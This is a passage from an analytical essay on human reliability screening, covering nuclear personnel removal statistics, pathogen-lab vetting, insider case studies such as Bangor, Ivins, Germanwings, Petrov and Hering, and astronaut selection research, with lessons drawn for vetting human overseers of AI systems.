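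The yearly figures add up to 66,133 removals, as do the separate counts by cause, although Abrams printed a total of 66,503. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of the removals, and mental, physical or character traits that would make a person's performance unreliable accounted for 20%. Courts-martial, serious civilian convictions and contempt for authority made up 16%, poor attitude or motivation 15%, alcohol 11% and negligence 8%. The attitude figure covers only 1978 to 1989.

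So the program mostly removed people for fairly ordinary impairment and misconduct. No category is specifically for spying or sabotage, although the categories could include a few such cases. The record is therefore more relevant to the risk that an overseer starts drinking than to the risk of a planned betrayal.

Public counts from after 1990 are much harder to find, although the services must still report to the Pentagon every year. Newer numbers would be hard to compare with Abrams's. The Air Force now certifies its security forces under a parallel program, so the total no longer includes them. It also records a single main cause for each removal and ranks drugs and alcohol ahead of medical and psychological causes, so a depressed officer who drinks would count as an alcohol case.

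### Were 1,900 unstable people in post?

Abrams concluded from the 1990 figure that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. I don't think this follows, and the same mistake would be easy to make with any program's removal counts.

The 1,900 people were removed over a whole year, but the claim is about how many unfit people were in post on a given day. If conditions are steady, the number of unfit people in post who will eventually be caught equals the number removed per year times the average delay, in years, between becoming unfit and being removed. Abrams's table doesn't give this delay. A delay of one month would mean about 160 people, one year 1,900, and two years 3,800.

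Many of the 1,900 were not unstable in any ordinary sense either. Abrams attributed about 27% of the removals in 1990, or roughly 510 people, to psychiatric or behavioral problems. A one-month delay before removal would leave about 43 of them in post on an average day. But people who are never caught don't appear in the count, so the true number of unstable people in post could still be above 1,900. Abrams was surely right that some unstable people held certificates, as killings by certified men from the Navy's Bangor submarine base had recently shown, but we can't work out how many from the removal count.

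### Why removals are not accidents prevented

To estimate how many accidents the removals prevented, an analyst would need to know how likely each removed person was to cause one if left in post. Nobody can observe this, because removal takes away the opportunity. The table is equally consistent with a chance of 1 in 10,000, which would mean the 66,133 removals prevented six or seven accidents, and a chance of 1 in 10 million, which would mean they almost certainly prevented none.

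The yearly totals add up to about 1.65 million person-years in the program, with no known unauthorized nuclear detonation. By a standard statistical rule, when an event has not happened in n trials, its rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), which here is about one detonation per 550,000 person-years. But this limit applies to the whole system, including the locks, the codes and the two-person rule, so we can't tell from it whether reliability screening contributed a lot or very little.

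A comparison with an unscreened force would help in principle. Abrams reported that Britain gave its nuclear personnel no special screening beyond the usual checks for military service, and Britain has had no unauthorized detonation either. But its force was much smaller, and unauthorized detonations are so rare that neither country would be likely to have one.

More common outcomes are easier to study, and the best evidence on them concerns drug testing. In 1980 nearly 40% of service members aged 18 to 25 said they had used drugs in the past 30 days, according to *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986). By 1985 the figure was about 14%, compared with 29% of civilians the same age, whereas earlier surveys had found similar rates in the two groups. Some of the drop may reflect concealment, since admitting drug use had become riskier. But the gap is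 large, and the share of all personnel reporting harmful effects from drugs also fell, from at least 13% in 1980 to under 4% in 1988. The testing covered all the armed forces, so this is evidence for random drug tests and not for the rest of the reliability program.

### Commanders' discretion and the 2014 reform

The program gives the final decision to a commander, who also has to keep the unit running. Abrams described an Army missile site where a company commander, knowing that replacements were hard to get, spent three months ignoring a subordinate's request for a drug detection program. The commander acted only after some of the soldiers were arrested. In another Army missile unit, 23 certified people identified as drug users kept their posts because there was too little hard evidence to deny them clearances.

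One response is to constrain commanders with detailed rules and inspections, but this creates other problems. In 2014, after missile officers were caught cheating on proficiency exams, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces. The reviewers criticized the reliability program as burdensome and too focused on paperwork and inspections. The Air Force began cutting administrative steps and returning responsibility to commanders.

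The current rules reflect that change. The 2015 manual makes the commander solely accountable for deciding who is fit and forbids lower levels of the organization from adding requirements. The Air Force's 2024 edition, which was meant to simplify the process further, warns against removing people merely to avoid risk.

It is hard to say whether the reform made the program safer. Inspectors can check that a form is complete much more easily than that a judgment is sound, so a heavily inspected unit will tend to fill out its forms well whether or not its judgments are sound. But the Army commander who ignored the drug problem had plenty of discretion and used it badly. Review by someone who doesn't have to cope with an empty post would address that problem more directly. The manual requires such a review when a commander removes someone, but not when a commander keeps someone whose reliability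 is in doubt.

### Why two reviews said no for pathogen research

In 2008 the FBI concluded that an Army scientist had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which raised the question of whether biologists needed a reliability program too. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on the misuse of biological research, and the National Research Council each considered the question. Neither recommended a national program modeled on the nuclear one.

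Biologists who wanted to work with *select agents*, the pathogens and toxins under the strictest federal controls, already had to pass an FBI check. The FBI searched records for specific disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction or a link to terrorism. A full reliability program could have added psychological evaluations, medical reviews, drug tests and continuous monitoring.

The reviewers found little evidence that these extra assessments could predict who would become an insider threat. The rare-failure problem recurs here with even less data, because there have been very few known attacks by laboratory insiders.

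Another worry was that screening would hurt recruitment. A microbiologist who objects to handing over medical and financial records can usually switch to an organism that isn't on the list of regulated organisms. If enough good researchers did this, work on vaccines and treatments would suffer, and the laboratories might end up with less capable staff. Missile crews have fewer alternatives, and they already accepted a good deal of intrusion when they joined the military. AI overseers would be more like the microbiologists, because few people can judge a disputed capability evaluation, and a rival developer would probably hire them without asking for their medical records.

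Both reviews put more weight on the culture of the laboratory, in which leaders take security seriously and colleagues feel able to raise concerns.

By the time of the reviews, the FBI had rejected 192 of 31,349 applications for access, or about 0.6%. The rate may have been low because universities and laboratories had already filtered their staff and people with disqualifying records mostly didn't apply, which left little for the FBI to find. Or the check may have been too shallow, because it could only find problems that had already left an official record. The scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters had kept access to dangerous pathogens for years.

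A good applicant pool and a weak check both produce few rejections, so the rejection rate can't be used to tell which reading is right. A deeper investigation of a random sample of approved people would be more informative. Finding almost nothing would support the reassuring reading, at least for the kinds of problem an investigation can find. Comparing the 0.6% with the military's 3% to 5% would not help, because the military figure counts people removed each year after they passed the entry screening.

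### The case for having a program anyway

Defenders of reliability programs can accept most of this. The reviewers were asking whether an assessment could predict a future attack, but much of the work in the nuclear programs is noticing problems that already exist, such as a colleague arriving drunk, which doesn't require a theory of who becomes a traitor.

A flag is also more likely to be correct when the problem is common. Suppose the screen from the overseer example, with an 80% hit rate and a 16% false-alarm rate, is used on a group in which 4% of people are impaired, which is about the military's average yearly removal rate. Roughly 1 flag in 6 would be correct, compared with 1 in 40 for the rare betrayer. Five false alarms for each real case is tolerable if a flag leads to a conversation with a doctor and a short suspension on full pay, but not if it ends a career.

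More recent data also support covering outside staff. Chirayath's *Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data* (2024) examined drug and alcohol test results from US nuclear power plants and transport industries. At the power plants, contractors and vendors failed random tests at substantially higher rates than permanent employees. Chirayath took the results as support for making human reliability programs standard in nationally important industries. The tests do identify people who use drugs or alcohol, but a failed test, like a decertification, cannot be counted as a prevented accident.

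None of these counts measures the harm a program does when it discourages people from seeking help. Someone who expects to lose a post after seeing a psychiatrist may decide not to see one, and the program then makes an impaired person harder to detect. How often this happens would depend on whether people believe that a suspension is temporary, and their best evidence is what happened to the last colleague who asked for help.

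US rules issued in 2012 require laboratories that hold the most dangerous biological agents, including anthrax bacteria, to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep assessing it afterwards. The rules leave much of the method to each laboratory, so what a researcher has to disclose can depend on where they work.

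## Case reports of people who passed screening

Counts of people removed from a program leave out the unfit people it never caught. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from investigations after a killing or a scandal. Unlike an annual total, a good investigation can show who knew about a problem and why they kept quiet.

### Four certified men at Bangor

In 1989 the Bangor submarine base in Washington State had about 5,000 servicemen, and 1,024 of them were certified for nuclear duties. Abrams recounts that within about a year, one certified man killed himself on duty there and three others with ties to the base committed murder.

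Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself in a guard tower in January 1989. For several weeks he had talked about suicide and stuck a threaded needle into his arms. He also said he was the reincarnation of a soldier who had died in Vietnam. If anyone had reported this behavior, he would have lost his certificate.

A year later Shyam Drizpaul, who worked on missile fire control aboard the submarine *Michigan*, shot two crewmates dead, then killed a pawnshop clerk and himself. The Navy later learned that people knew he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

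In both cases, the safeguard that should have worked was the duty of certified people to report on each other. It relied on men informing on someone they lived and worked with.

The other two cases are harder to learn from because Abrams mentions no warning signs for either man. Tommy Metcalf, a fire-control technician on another submarine, suffocated an elderly couple in July 1989 after answering their advertisement. William Pawlyk, a commander who had served at Bangor and by then led a reserve unit in Portland, stabbed two people to death in August. There may have been no warning signs, in which case no safeguard in the program failed. But recent reviews had found nothing wrong with Jelly or Drizpaul either, so a clean file is weak evidence that colleagues had seen nothing.

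### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

The FBI blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on Bruce Ivins, a longtime researcher at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. The letters infected at least 22 people and killed five. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

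If the FBI was right, the warning signs were serious. In 2000 Ivins had told a counselor about a plan to poison a young woman, and he had described paranoid thoughts in emails to a colleague. A panel of behavioral experts later reviewed his psychiatric records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from secret work. He had disclosed some treatment and signed releases, so the Army could have obtained much of this information, but nobody followed up. The medical and security review failed, and reading his files would probably have done more good than adding another questionnaire.

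Ivins's apparent motives would also have been hard to screen for. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), a paper for managers of nuclear sites, describes his apparent aim as reviving national interest in the anthrax threat. He had helped develop a controversial anthrax vaccine and earned patent fees from it, and he wanted to impress a woman at work. Bunn and Sagan think he didn't intend to kill many people, since he could have killed far more. He would have passed a screen for terrorist sympathies and might have scored high on a test of commitment to biodefense.

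### Cheating on the missile exams

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency exams. At one point it had taken 92 officers off duty, nearly half of the base's launch officers. Investigators discovered the cheating by chance during a drug inquiry.

Some officers cheated, and others knew and kept quiet. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed they needed perfect scores to be promoted, so an exam meant to show who needed more training became a competition for promotion. The duty to report colleagues could have exposed the cheating, but it works badly when so many colleagues are involved. The two-person rule is also weaker if both members of a crew have cheated on the same exam.

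Behavior this common can be explained without assuming that the people involved had unusually bad character. Bunn and Sagan describe similar behavior among guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. The contractor that employed the guards earned $2.2 million in bonuses for their performance in mock attacks. Up to three weeks before an exercise, managers told the guards which buildings the attackers would target and how many attackers to expect.

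According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFGSC Rolls Out Missileer Cure*, the Air Force responded by giving new launch officers time to master the weapon system before holding them to the standard of experienced commanders. It also changed formal evaluations to once every 15 to 18 months. These changes seem sensible because they reduce the reward for cheating. An AI developer that ranked its overseers by their scores on a repeated test could expect cheating too.

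### An astronaut and an airline pilot

Lisa Nowak, a Navy captain and NASA astronaut, flew on the space shuttle in July 2006. The following February, police arrested her in Florida after she drove there from Houston and attacked a woman who was dating another astronaut. Nowak had recently separated from her husband. NASA had screened her psychologically when it selected her about ten years earlier, but it had no routine psychological checkup for astronauts who weren't preparing for long missions. It later decided to add one to the annual physical.

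A checkup might have revealed the strain she was under, but she would have known that a candid answer could keep her off a flight. The same incentive had far worse results at Germanwings, a German airline. On March 24, 2015, co-pilot Andreas Lubitz locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

The licensing authority knew that Lubitz had interrupted his training because of depression in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate carried a note about it. Neither the authority nor the airline knew that he had become ill again. From December 2014 he saw several doctors, one of whom recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital two weeks before the crash. Doctors had signed him off work, but he hid this from his employer and kept flying.

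Lubitz's doctors knew the most about his illness, but none of them told the airline or the authority. German law let doctors break confidentiality to prevent serious harm, but it also punished unjustified disclosure and left the boundary unclear. Lubitz had financial reasons to stay silent, since he still owed money for his training and his insurance would not have made up for the income he stood to lose. The medical examination depended on him to report his own illness. The armored cockpit door, which airlines had installed to stop hijackers, kept the captain out.

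### How aviation changed its disclosure rules

After the crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended that two authorized people stay in the cockpit at all times. It relaxed the recommendation in 2016 to let airlines assess the risk themselves. The more lasting changes dealt with disclosure. Since February 2021, European airlines have had to arrange a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying for them, and give pilots access to a program that offers support from trained colleagues.

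In the United States, pilots taking antidepressants could not fly until 2010. That year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing four of the drugs, under medical supervision, and offered a temporary amnesty to pilots who had been secretly taking them. A committee that the FAA set up in December 2023 recommended letting pilots disclose past treatment without punishment and requiring fewer reports about talk therapy. In 2024 the FAA allowed more antidepressants and made certification easier for some pilots with uncomplicated anxiety or depression. In September 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the FAA to revise its rules to encourage pilots to seek help and disclose it.

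These rules accept some risk from pilots who are being treated so that fewer pilots hide an illness. That seems like a good trade, since a doctor can monitor a condition only after learning about it. Crash statistics can't confirm this, because deliberate crashes are too rare. A regulator could learn more by tracking whether disclosures rise and how many of the pilots who disclose return to work.

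A developer would find it harder to encourage AI overseers to disclose illness if only two or three people could do the job. Even with full pay guaranteed, an overseer may hide an illness because nobody else can cover the shift. A trained deputy would help.

### Why people who saw the signs did nothing

Bunn and Sagan's most detailed example of ignored warning signs is Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009. Over several years he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors. But removing an officer took a lot of work, and the Army wanted to keep people with his specialty. Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for political statements would look discriminatory. Others knew that he would soon transfer to another base and no longer be their responsibility.

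Hasan's poor work was also missing from the records that moved with him between posts. His evaluations were all positive, and staff at each post destroyed their detailed files when an officer left. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew about his emails to a suspected terrorist, but each thought the other was watching for more.

A rule that people must report concerns about a colleague achieves little if reporting is likely to hurt the person who reports and transferring the colleague is easy. In an AI company, a manager who doubts an overseer's judgment might recommend a transfer, or say nothing before a big release. Bunn and Sagan suggest testing how well reports get through, which seems more informative than asking staff whether they would report.

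Bunn and Sagan also warn that organizations with carefully screened staff tend to think betrayal happens elsewhere. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, both Sikhs, assassinated her after she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple. Officials had proposed moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused because it would damage her standing as a secular leader. Bunn and Sagan fault her for overruling security staff on political grounds. But the proposal would have treated every Sikh guard as a suspect, when presumably nearly all were loyal. Limiting what any two guards could do on their own would have avoided that injustice.

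Requiring two people doesn't help if someone can coerce or recruit both. In 2004, robbers in Northern Ireland held the families of two bank managers hostage to get into a vault that needed both men to open it, and took £26 million. Prosecutors charged one manager as a willing participant, but a court acquitted him. Groups of insiders committed about 10% of the crimes in one database of thefts from guarded sites. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries with weapons-usable material, no respondent rated a conspiracy of insiders as a highly credible threat.

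Insiders can also study the safeguards. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. A release officer would likewise know which logs the security team reads, so someone outside the officer's control should choose some of the checks.

Resentment also recurs in these cases. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 92% of the cases followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. Screening might add to resentment if people find it unfair. The National Research Council took this concern seriously but found no clear evidence that screening changes how people who pass it later behave.

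### What a collection of disasters leaves out

The same sabotage study found that 97% of the insiders had worried a supervisor or coworker beforehand. The researchers started with known saboteurs, so this figure doesn't show how likely an employee whose behavior worries a colleague is to commit sabotage. If one employee in 1,000 is a saboteur and 10% of the others also worry a colleague at some point, only about 1 in 100 of the employees who worry a colleague is a saboteur.

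People who behave oddly and then do their jobs well for thirty years don't appear in case reports. Neither do people whom a supervisor helped in time, so the cases can't show how often a safeguard works.

We also can't tell from these case reports whether Bangor was unusual. The US murder rate at the time was roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, the 76,588 people in the program in 1989 would commit about seven killings a year. If they were spread over 75 bases of about 1,000 people each, chance alone would lead to two or more killings at at least one base in about one year out of four. This estimate is crude, since young men kill more often than average and screening should have lowered the rate. But a cluster at one base, noticed afterwards, is weak evidence that the program was failing everywhere.

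The reports are much better evidence about mechanisms. A single case can show that a warning can stay among shipmates, or that a patient can hide a sick note from an employer. A program designer can fix those weaknesses without knowing how common they are.

### Petrov and the five missiles

All these cases involve someone who should have been removed from a post. Programs can also lose people they should keep, especially if they mistake questioning a rule for unreliability.

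On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest", and his instructions were to rely on the computer. Petrov told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

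Petrov explained his doubts thirty years later in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). Radar operators had seen no missiles, and he found it suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 checks so cleanly. He put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) adds that he spent most of his working time fine-tuning the warning software, which the Soviet Union had put into service before it was fully ready. His work on the software probably helped him more than a general willingness to disobey.

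Petrov probably deserves less credit for preventing a nuclear war than popular accounts often give him. The alarm went to his superiors automatically, several levels of command would have assessed it, and Soviet plans called for launching only after nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory. Still, he didn't know what his superiors would do with a confirmed alert. If they would have waited for explosions anyway, wrongly calling the alarm false would have left them somewhat less time to prepare, while wrongly confirming it could have pushed them toward war. His choice was therefore reasonable even at 50-50 odds that the alarm was real.

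Petrov said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and thought that his colleagues, trained to obey orders, would have raised the alarm. This is plausible, but nobody can check it, and one man's memory is weak evidence for recruiting civilians. His superiors reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook rather than for the decision.

### Hering's question

Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to be a missile launch officer in California in 1973. The course covered many checks on launch crews but none on the president. Hering asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. His instructor asked him to put the question in writing, and the Air Force soon pulled him out of the course.

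In the letter, which he read aloud in Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), Hering wrote that he would turn the key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience". According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), the Air Force told him that the answer was beyond his "need to know". He asked for other duties, but the Air Force permanently disqualified him from the reliability program, took away his security clearance and eventually made him retire.

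General Russell Dougherty, who headed the Strategic Air Command, wrote instead that Hering had repeatedly promised to turn the key but added a personal condition each time, such as being convinced that the launch was a moral necessity. Hering told Radiolab that this was false. The letter supports Hering, though he may have said more at the hearings. Depending on whose account is right, the Air Force removed Hering either because his obedience was conditional or because he refused to drop a question.

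### The case for obedience, and its limits

The military has a serious reason for wanting compliance, because nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy believing that the United States would strike back. Sonya McMullen, a former launch officer, told Radiolab that the threat fails if the other side doubts this. Launch crews also have only minutes to act and hardly any information about the wider situation, so their doubts would seldom be well informed.

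Civilian control is another reason. *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (Wellerstein, 2017) cites Air Force doctrine that using nuclear weapons is "a political decision and not a military one". An officer who feels free to disobey a president's order to launch may also feel free to disobey an order not to launch.

These arguments support obedience by crews in the bunker, but they don't justify leaving Hering's question unanswered. If crews can't judge an order, somebody above them should be able to. Officers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and Hudson Institute's *Trump, National Command Authority, and Lawful Orders* quotes General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, on their yearly training in the law of armed conflict. But Lawfare, a legal affairs site, published an argument that a president's nuclear order would be lawful, which would leave an officer who thought it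 merely reckless with little legal protection.

Robert Kehler, who had held the same command, told a Senate committee that he would have said "I'm not ready to proceed" if he thought an order had not been properly vetted. When asked what would have happened next, he said he didn't know, according to The Hill's *Retired general says officers can refuse nuclear strike order, but process murky*. William Perry, a former defense secretary, told Radiolab that nobody has the right to countermand the president's decision.

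Hering's case shows that a reliability program can remove someone for persistent questioning, but not how often this happens. Abrams's figures include about 10,000 removals for poor attitude or motivation, but they don't separate people who asked awkward questions from people who were careless or fed up. They also don't count trainees who heard about Hering and kept quiet, and neither does any other source. The program didn't filter out every independent thinker, though. Bruce Blair served as a launch officer in the same period and, according to Slate, worked out how to launch missiles without authorization. He later became a prominent critic of the command system.

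An AI developer has less reason to want unquestioning overseers. A release officer's readiness to sign does not deter an enemy, and delaying a release by a week to answer a question will usually do far less harm than approving a dangerous model. Obedience matters more when someone with proper authority orders a shutdown, because the engineer on call should stop the system first and raise any objections afterward. The same person may be responsible for both approving releases and carrying out shutdowns, so a single "attitude" rating would be a poor way to judge them. If a developer removes an overseer soon after that person objects to a release, somebody outside management should review the reasons.

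## Studies linking astronauts' traits to selection and performance

Space agencies have put a lot of work into choosing people for traits that should make them good at the job, whereas nuclear reliability programs mostly look for reasons to remove someone. The agencies also have far more applicants than they need. Even so, nobody has shown that the traits they test for predict how well an astronaut performs in flight.

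### From 3,535 applicants to nine

NASA chose its 2009 class as the space shuttle neared retirement, so it wanted people suited to months on a space station. According to *NASA Astronaut Selection 2009*, NASA received 3,535 applications and invited 123 people to Houston for a first round of psychological tests, a medical review and an interview with the selection board. (Slides for the same talk, by Holland, Sipes and colleagues (2011), give 113.) NASA invited 48 back for medical testing, more behavioral assessments and a second interview, then chose nine. The process took 17 months, and psychologists were directly involved for six or seven of them.

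NASA therefore rejected about 97% of applicants before psychological testing. In NASA's *So You Want to be an Astronaut?* (2024), the agency's selection manager says rating panels read résumés and check references at this stage. The selection board has 12 to 15 members, mostly current astronauts.

In September 2025, NASA introduced its latest astronaut class, ten people chosen from more than 8,000 applicants (NASA, 2025). *HHPC Teams Join Forces to Execute the Selection Process* (2025), a newsletter article from the contractor KBR, describes the screening. Groups of 12 applicants arrived twice a week for five weeks, and everyone took psychological tests and had a psychological or psychiatric interview. In the second round, applicants did individual exercises in a space station mockup and team exercises outdoors. Trainers also pushed them to exhaustion in group workouts, which astronauts on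 the selection board said let them see the applicants differently.

The ten should finish training in 2027, according to collectSPACE's *NASA is recruiting new astronauts who could help build a moon base* (2026). NASA opened applications for the next class on November 7 and closed them on December 3 (NASA, 2026).

### From psychiatric screening to job analysis

Holland (2000) recounts in *Forty Years of Psychological and Psychiatric Selection of NASA Astronauts* that, for many years, NASA's psychological selection consisted of psychiatric screening for mental illness. This screening gave the selection board little help in choosing among the many healthy, accomplished applicants who remained.

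Longer missions made the gap more obvious. Shuttle flights lasted about two weeks, and some astronauts believed that anybody can get along with anybody for that long. In *Critical Astronaut Proficiencies Required for Long-Duration Space Flight*, Galarza and Holland (1999) asked experts which non-technical skills mattered on long and short missions. The experts rated certain skills in teamwork and group living as more important on long ones. In a companion paper, *Selecting Astronauts for Long-Duration Space Missions* (1999), they reported that scores on some personality and biographical tests were related to these skills. But they measured the skills by expert and interview ratings, so the result doesn't show that high scorers did better in space.

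In a *job analysis*, researchers ask people who know a job what it requires, then base selection on the answers. Barrett, Holland and Vessey describe NASA's most recent full job analysis, from around 2014, in *Identifying the "Right Stuff"*. They interviewed 23 astronauts and three behavioral health specialists and drew up a list of 18 competencies. They then sent a survey to 28 experts, 15 of whom rated how important each competency would be on four kinds of mission.

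The table gives average ratings for seven competencies on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings come from a NASA evidence review by Landon, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), *Risk of Performance and Behavioral Health Decrements Due to Inadequate Cooperation, Coordination*.

| Competency | Up to 6 months, low orbit | Up to 12 months, low orbit | Up to 12 months, deep space | 12 to 36 months, deep space |
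|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 79 | 83 | 94 | 95 |
| Technical skill | 76 | 74 | 90 | 94 |
| Small-group living | 71 | 79 | 92 | 94 |
| Judgment | 79 | 81 | 90 | 93 |
| Teamwork | 82 | 83 | 91 | 92 |
| Emotional independence | 60 | 66 | 81 | 86 |
| Confidence | 74 | 74 | 79 | 81 |

Small-group living ranked 13th for the shortest mission and third for the longest. Apart from shifts like this, the ratings don't differ much between competencies. All 18 competencies scored at least 75 for the longest mission, so the ratings are little help to a selector choosing between a calm candidate and a technically brilliant one.

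The experts also said which competencies a person needs when hired, and their top five were sociability, adaptability, motivation, communication and teamwork. Judgment wasn't among them, though it ranked in the top five for importance on every mission type. Perhaps the experts thought that judgment could be taught, or that anyone who reached the final rounds of selection would already have enough of it.

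A job analysis can support a test's *content validity*, the degree to which the test samples the tasks of the job, but it can't show that people with higher scores do the job better. The experts in Barrett and colleagues' analysis were also partly guessing, because nobody has yet flown a mission to Mars. AI developers have the same problem with jobs overseeing systems far more capable than today's. They could still interview the few people who have approved releases or reviewed risk reports, which would cost little and probably produce a better list of requirements than one person's intuition.

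### How colleagues rated 65 astronauts

The main American studies used colleagues' opinions to measure astronauts' performance. Rose and colleagues (1993), in *Assessments of Astronaut Effectiveness*, found that ratings by peers and supervisors were reliable and agreed fairly well. The raters therefore shared a view of each person, but such a view can reflect likability or reputation as well as competence.

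Most of the studies use one of two sets of traits. The *Big Five* are neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety, anger and low mood), extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The *Personal Characteristics Inventory* covers drive to achieve goals and warmth toward other people, each of which has a good and a bad side. For example, drive can turn into egotism.

Rose, Helmreich and colleagues gave a version of this inventory to 66 shuttle astronauts and reported the results in an early conference abstract, *Validation of Astronaut Psychological "Select-In" Criteria*. Astronauts who combined strong achievement motivation with good interpersonal skills were the most likely to be placed by their peers among the five best, and the least likely to be placed among the five worst.

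Rose and colleagues (1994), in *Psychological Predictors of Astronaut Effectiveness*, examined data on 65 astronauts and found that five personality subscales were related to effectiveness in some form. More effective astronauts were less impatient and irritable, less egotistical, more agreeable and less open to new ideas and experiences. They also scored higher on traits the researchers summarized as "subordinate and gullible".

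The relationships were nonlinear. People with high levels of undesirable traits such as irritability appeared at every level of effectiveness, but people with low levels appeared only among the most effective. If 22 of the 65 astronauts were highly effective, and 12 of those 22 were the only people with low irritability, choosing only those 12 would guarantee good astronauts but reject the other 10 highly effective ones. NASA could accept that loss, but a developer with six candidates for an overseer's post probably could not.

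There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The astronauts were already in the corps, so their answers didn't affect whether they got in, while applicants have much more reason to describe themselves as patient and modest. The result could also be due to chance. Comparing 14 scales with four kinds of rating means making 56 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three "significant" results.

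Even if all five relationships are real, the ones for openness and deference would be awkward for choosing AI overseers. Rose and colleagues suggested that openness captures a free-floating intellectual curiosity, which might well distract someone who has to follow a procedure in orbit. But a release officer has to take an unexpected objection seriously, and Max Harms wanted principals who change their minds when shown a good argument. Deference is a bigger problem than openness. A crew may rate a deferential colleague highly for being easy to work with, but a deferential overseer might approve whatever the chief executive wants.

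### Does personality predict who gets in?

NASA's choices seem to have had little to do with these traits. Musson, Sandal and Helmreich (2004), in *Personality characteristics and trait clusters in final stage astronaut selection*, studied 259 finalists who took the Personal Characteristics Inventory between 1989 and 1995. The 63 finalists NASA chose and the 196 it rejected did not differ on the inventory, or on a short Big Five questionnaire that 147 of the finalists took. With groups of 63 and 196, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so the researchers could easily have missed a small difference on the inventory but probably not a large one.

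The European Space Agency (ESA) put more emphasis on selecting in. *Psychometric Personality Differences Between Candidates in Astronaut Selection* (Mittelstädt, Pecena and colleagues, 2016) followed 902 candidates through ESA's 2008–2009 campaign. In the first phase, candidates took aptitude tests of memory, attention, spatial ability, mental arithmetic, multitasking and English, and needed a minimum score on each. Only 192 passed. Candidates also filled in two personality questionnaires, but ESA did not base decisions directly on them.

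Those 192 went on to group exercises and interviews. A panel of an astronaut, a personnel officer and two psychologists then rated each person's overall suitability from 1 to 9. The panel recommended the 46 people it rated 7 or higher.

Neuroticism was the trait that differed most clearly between the groups. It averaged 49.8 among people who failed the aptitude tests, 45.4 among those who failed the second phase and 41.6 among those recommended. The gap between those who failed the aptitude tests and those recommended is about half a standard deviation. But the difference between those who failed the second phase and those recommended was not statistically significant, so the evidence that neuroticism mattered comes mainly from the aptitude tests. Mittelstädt and colleagues suggest that anxious candidates may have performed below their ability because most people can take the test only once.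 If so, the agency rejected some able people because they were nervous, though staying calm under pressure is presumably also useful in orbit.

Among the 192 people whom the panel rated, no Big Five factor correlated significantly with the rating. Achievement motivation had the strongest correlation of all the scales, at r = 0.19, which accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in ratings. Vitality, a measure of physical robustness and athletic ambition, was next at 0.18, and a narrower trait, openness to new activities, reached 0.14.

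These results may be even weaker than they look. Mittelstädt and colleagues correlated the panel's rating with 11 scales from one questionnaire and with 5 factors and 30 narrower traits from the other. Three of these 46 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The strongest would not remain significant after a standard correction for the 11 scales in its own questionnaire. The panel also took all the collected data into account. If that included the questionnaires, a small correlation could simply mean that the panel members had read them.

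Mittelstädt and colleagues think they found more than Musson and colleagues did because ESA was looking for the most suitable applicants, while NASA in the early 1990s was mostly screening out unsuitable ones. That is possible, but the European results are so small that there may be little to explain.

Both studies have a more basic limit because they predict only the selectors' opinions. A trait may correlate with a panel's rating because it matters for the job or because the panel likes it. Vitality, for example, may simply help a candidate make a better impression in an interview, and the later medical examination would have caught poor health anyway. A trait the panel ignored could still matter in flight. The American findings would be consistent with each other if NASA's board took little account of traits that colleagues later valued.

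### Small groups of very similar people

Finalists in an astronaut selection have strong careers and wanted to apply, which probably excludes most very anxious people. This leads to *range restriction*, the weakening of a measured correlation when a study includes only people who already passed a selection.

Selection can greatly weaken the observed correlation between a trait and performance. If the correlation is 0.30 among all potential applicants and selection halves the spread of the trait, the correlation among those selected is about 0.16. In a study of 65 astronauts, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant, so the study would miss the real relationship about three times out of four. When the study did detect it, the estimate would be too high, because only estimates above 0.24 would be significant and the true correlation in this group is 0.16.

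In the European data, most of the narrowing apparently happened before the testing began. The standard deviation of neuroticism was 15.7 among people who failed the first phase and not much smaller, at 14.2, among those recommended. To solve the problem, researchers would therefore need to include not only candidates who failed but also people who never applied.

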